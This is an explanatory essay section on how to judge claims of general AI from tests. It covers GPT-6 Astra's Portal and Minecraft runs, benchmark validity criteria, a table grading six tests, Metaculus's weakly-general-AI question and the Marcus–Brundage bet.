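Fair comparisons with people are harder. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* describes a run through Portal, a three-dimensional puzzle game. The game stayed paused while Astra thought, and the harness told Astra where the player was standing. The run took about 24 hours, but a video without the pauses lasts about two hours. Either figure could be fair to compare with a person's time, depending on whether the person could also pause to plan each set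 of moves. The enthusiast who built the harness says the run shouldn't be treated as a benchmark.

Cost matters because unlimited money can buy unlimited attempts, and practice matters for the reasons Chollet gave. Nobody can fully count the practice a language model gets in training, but developers can disclose whether they trained it on the game or on similar games.

A long run can also depend heavily on luck. Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, had Astra play the building and survival game Minecraft for 141 hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes*. Astra had stored its best equipment in a chest when a Creeper, an exploding monster, destroyed both the chest and the bed that marked its restarting point. Astra then did little but grow potatoes for several hours. It still got further than any earlier AI in this test.

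Without the explosion, the run might have gone much better. But a long game is supposed to test how a player recovers from setbacks, so the potato farming is evidence too. Several runs would show how far Astra usually gets and how it usually responds to setbacks. Only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used any statistical test or estimate of uncertainty to compare results.

### Predicting what lies outside the test

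Criterion validity matters most for a sufficient indicator, because a claim of general intelligence is mainly about tasks that aren't in the test. Convergent validity is easier to check, but Desai and colleagues note that researchers have properly validated few benchmarks, if any, so two benchmarks may agree because they have the same flaw. Discriminant validity needs care, since a test of general intelligence should correlate with tests of many different abilities, but its scores shouldn't depend much on things like answer format or how well a model sees pixel art.

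To establish criterion validity, researchers would have to test many models and check whether those with higher scores also do better at something else that matters. One model's scores can't show this. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that Astra scored 59.3% on a benchmark of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on one of automating multi-step work. Both scores are far below its 99.9% on the games in ARC-AGI-3, but the tests use different scales, so the games might still predict which of two models would be better at office work.

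People often fill this gap by joining several studies together. One study might link a benchmark to coding skill, and another might link coding skill to useful software. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, explains why this can fail even if every study is sound. In symbols,

Warr(C₁) ∧ Warr(C₂) ⇏ Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁)

which means that having good grounds for each of two inferences does not guarantee good grounds for the inference that joins them.

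In one of Reynolds's examples, a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when it has the relevant documents. In a second study, lawyers check memos from a product that finds the documents itself, and they catch 99% of its invented citations. These results don't show that the finished memos are reliable, because neither study measured omissions. If the product overlooks a crucial case in 20% of memos and the lawyers don't search for missing cases, those memos will be seriously wrong even though both figures are correct.

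Reynolds recommends checking that two studies match in system, population of tasks, conditions, outcome and period before combining them. Many arguments about coding fail this check. For example, SWE-bench and the study of GitHub developers differ in systems, tasks and outcomes, so nobody can work out from a SWE-bench score how much more software a company would release.

Matching studies can still mislead. Suppose that systems with higher benchmark scores write memos with fewer mistakes, and that reviewers catch 90% of mistakes on average. If the best systems' remaining mistakes are mostly omissions that reviewers rarely notice, reviewers will catch far fewer than 90% of them. Someone choosing the best system needs to know the catch rate for that system's mistakes, which can't be read from the average.

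A law firm can avoid these problems by checking a sample of its own finished memos, without having to know whether the model has general legal ability. Someone who claims that a system is AGI can't do the same, because the claim covers more kinds of task than anyone could sample directly.

As Reynolds points out, a system that passes tests in law, mathematics, coding and spatial reasoning may have general ability, or it may just be good at short tasks in familiar formats. Both explanations predict the same results, and adding more subjects would not show which is right if the new tasks were also short and in familiar formats. Testers need to vary whatever the narrower explanation depends on, in this case the length and format of the tasks.

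### Setting the conditions in advance

Testers who choose the scoring rule after seeing the results can often find one that gives the answer they want. This applies to sceptics as much as to companies. ARC Prize had reasonable explanations for changing its human comparison and adding a second harness after ARC-AGI-3 came out. It also published Astra's scores in both harnesses, so readers could see how much the choice of harness mattered.

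The test also needs a fixed pass mark. Without one, the same score can lead one person to announce AGI and another to ask for a harder test.

### Six tests against the criteria

In the table, "ability battery" means the ten-domain battery by Hendrycks and colleagues, and "work trials" means GDPval and the Remote Labor Index. The marks are judgements based on the results described earlier, and some could reasonably be a grade higher or lower.

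| Criterion | Pokémon run | SWE-bench Verified | ARC-AGI-3 | Ability battery | AI GameStore | Work trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | No: a finish is clear, the ability behind it isn't | Yes: fixing real software issues | Yes: learning unfamiliar rules efficiently | Yes: the abilities of a well-educated adult | Yes: learning games that people enjoy | Yes: work that experts or clients would accept |
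| Coverage | No: one game | No: 12 Python projects | Partly: varied games, all on grids | Partly: ten abilities, little on pursuing goals | Partly: 100 games, all short | Partly: many jobs, clear instructions |
| No special training | No: walkthroughs are online | No: models recall the fixes | Partly: private games, known format | Partly: no fixed questions, known abilities | Partly: private games based on popular ones | Partly: companies train for similar work |
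| Harness | No: differs between runs | Partly: fixed tests, varying harness | Yes: a Standard harness for all | No: graders decide which aids count | Yes: one harness for the main results | Partly: same instructions, different tools |
| Human results | No: only rough playing times | No: the human authors knew the code | Partly: people kept their memory between moves | No: the standard is an ideal adult | Partly: people had no pauses | Yes: professionals did the same tasks |
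| Time, cost and practice | No: Fable 5's full run has no published cost | No: the score ignores all three | Partly: actions and cost, not training | Partly: speed only | Partly: equal game time only | Partly: human hours, not practice |
| Enough runs | No: usually one | Yes: 500 tasks | Partly: 55 games | No: two models, marked by hand | Partly: three runs, wide uncertainty | Yes: hundreds of tasks |
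| Prediction | Unknown: nobody has checked | Partly: rankings carry over, accepted fixes lag | Unknown: mixed results elsewhere | Unknown: too few models | Unknown: too few models | Partly: close to real jobs, but results conflict |
| Set in advance | No: developers changed the help | Partly: fixed tests, many broken | Partly: scoring changed after launch | Partly: fixed weights, flexible tests | Partly: fixed rules, changing games | Yes: tasks and grading came first |

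The work trials do best and the Pokémon run does worst. Adding up the marks would be a mistake, because a strength on one criterion often can't make up for a weakness on another. For example, having 500 tasks helps little if a model remembers the answers.

Some of the gaps would be fairly easy to fix. Researchers could deal with most of the problems in the Pokémon column by repeating runs in one public harness, on a rearranged map like the one Hu plans, and having people play the same version. The results would still cover only one game. Prediction is the hardest criterion to meet, because researchers need results from many models on both the test and the outside tasks, and developers may start training for the test before those results are in.

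### Metaculus's "weakly general AI" question

Some tests try to solve the coverage problem by requiring a system to pass several very different tasks. Metaculus, a forecasting website, asks when the first "weakly general" AI system will appear. Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, an earlier version of the question, requires a single system that can do all of the following:

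- pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver medal in the Loebner Prize, a contest for programs that converse like people
- score at least 90% on a Winograd schema test, which checks whether a reader knows what an ambiguous pronoun refers to
- match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages
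- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and explore all 24 rooms in the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play

The system must also be able to do things like explain its exam answers or describe what it sees in the game. This requirement is meant to rule out a bundle of four specialised programs, which was also a problem for Nilsson's employment test.

In late October 2026, Metaculus still listed *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) as open. The median forecast was 3 September 2027, and the middle half of the forecast ran from 23 September 2026 to 1 November 2029. That range could begin in the past because the question resolves to the date on which someone first publicly described the successful system, even if people only confirm later that it qualifies. In August 2025, the median was 19 April 2027, so it moved between four and five months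 later over 14 months.

People disagree about which condition is the obstacle. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023), a LessWrong post, calls the Turing test the hardest condition because it is the only one in which someone is trying to make the system fail. According to Blockchain News, Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, said in February 2026 that AI had met every condition except the Atari game.

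The Turing test condition is also vague. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021), a separate question about the medal, resolved as "ambiguous". Forecasters on the main question therefore have to guess what judges would have accepted under a defunct standard.

The rules require that a system has seen fewer than ten SAT exams in training, but they set no similar limit on walkthroughs of Montezuma's Revenge. A developer that trains on much of the internet could hardly guarantee that it had met the SAT limit. The rules also don't specify how to count 100 hours of play if the game pauses while the model thinks, as Portal did for Astra.

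A "confident credible statement" from the developers can settle the question, although they have an obvious interest in the answer. The four tasks are also a very small sample, and none requires a system to remember anything for a month or decide what needs doing at work. Metaculus describes this as a somewhat lower bar than another of its questions, and the word "weakly" in the current title is apt. A yes would show little more than that a system had met these four conditions.

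### The bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage

Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, set a much harder test. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, dated 30 December 2024, they bet on whether AI could do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. They agreed that doing eight would be strong evidence of generality.

| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film; understand a new novel; write accurate short biographies and obituaries; learn almost any new video game in minutes or hours |
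| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases; write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert |
| The most proficient people | Write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre discoveries; turn written mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check |

If AI can do fewer than eight, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. If it can do eight or more, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. The bet would be financially fair only if Brundage had a 91% chance of winning.

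The judges have yet to rule on the bet. In January 2025, the 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning, but that was long before the current models. *On Progress Toward AGI*, a discussion on Physics Forums, quotes Marcus's view from September 2026 that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. Marcus is a party to the bet, however. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 bear on the video game task, but those games are much simpler than most commercial ones, and Portal took Astra about a day.

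The list covers far more than Metaculus's four conditions, but the rule for combining the tasks is odd. Only six of the ten are at the ordinary or expert level, so AI must also do at least two of the four hardest for Brundage to win the bet. He would still win if AI failed only the film and video game tasks, which test abilities that nearly every adult has, but he would lose if it failed three of the hardest tasks, which almost nobody can do.

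The conditions are also loose. Judges have broad discretion over standards such as "Pulitzer-caliber". Developers can tailor a system to each task, within suggested limits of $1 million in computing and ten person-weeks of work. Skilled people can add a lot of knowledge about a task in that time, as the small Pokémon network showed. The rules exclude both a system built entirely for one task and a set of ten completely separate systems, but leave everything in between to the judges.

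Marcus and Brundage also changed the mathematics task after a mathematician raised concerns, limiting it to proofs that mostly use results already in computer-readable libraries. An AI would have to convert 20 out of 20 such proofs. The change made the task clearer and somewhat easier, but it shows how hard it is to write conditions that don't need revising.

### Do the criteria move the goalposts?

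One objection is that these criteria only move the goalposts again. Marcus's own bets partly support this objection. *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022) proposed a bet in which passing three of five tests would be enough for AGI. The bet with Brundage requires eight out of ten and includes prize-winning books and discoveries.

However, the later bet doesn't cancel the earlier offer. Anyone can still judge AI by the 2022 tests, and if it passes three of them, Marcus will have been wrong by the standard he set then. The main benefit of fixing conditions in advance is that people can still change their minds about what AGI requires, but everyone can see that they have done so.

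The nine criteria also apply to tests rather than machines. Psychologists were already discussing construct validity, or whether a test measures what it is meant to measure, in the 1950s. No test has yet met all nine criteria. If a system passed one that did, and sceptics rejected the result without finding a fault in the test, it would be fair to accuse them of moving the goalposts.

### Would any human pass?

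Another objection is that these standards are so high that people would fail them too, which is a real problem for both conjunctive tests. Metaculus requires a 75th-percentile SAT score, which about three-quarters of students don't reach, though it describes its conditions as easy for a typical college-educated person. The bet is far harder. The novelist Larry McMurtry won both a Pulitzer Prize and an Oscar for screenwriting, but to meet the bet's conditions he would also have needed to write legal briefs and 10,000 lines of bug-free code.

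Passing a test can be sufficient to show general intelligence even if no human could pass it, but it isn't necessary. Nearly all generally intelligent beings would fail to write a Pulitzer-calibre book, so an AI's failure to write one doesn't show that it lacks general intelligence.

A test that required a perfect record on 100 sampled tasks would reject almost everyone, because a person who fails 5% of ordinary tasks has less than a 1% chance of passing 100 in a row. Combining easy tasks has the same effect, as the earlier example of ten independent tests showed. These calculations assume that results on different tasks are independent, but human abilities tend to be correlated, so more people would pass than the calculations suggest. The only way to find out how many is to give people the whole test.

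That is one reason human results belong among the criteria. Testers could then set the pass mark at a level most adults reach, allowing for mistakes and providing other versions for people who can't see the screen. They would still have to choose which people set the standard, and IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* notes that experts can disagree about this as well as about which tasks should count. A pass mark based on typical adults suits a definition of AGI that requires the range of abilities an ordinary person has, but OpenAI's definition would require a comparison with people who do each job for a living.
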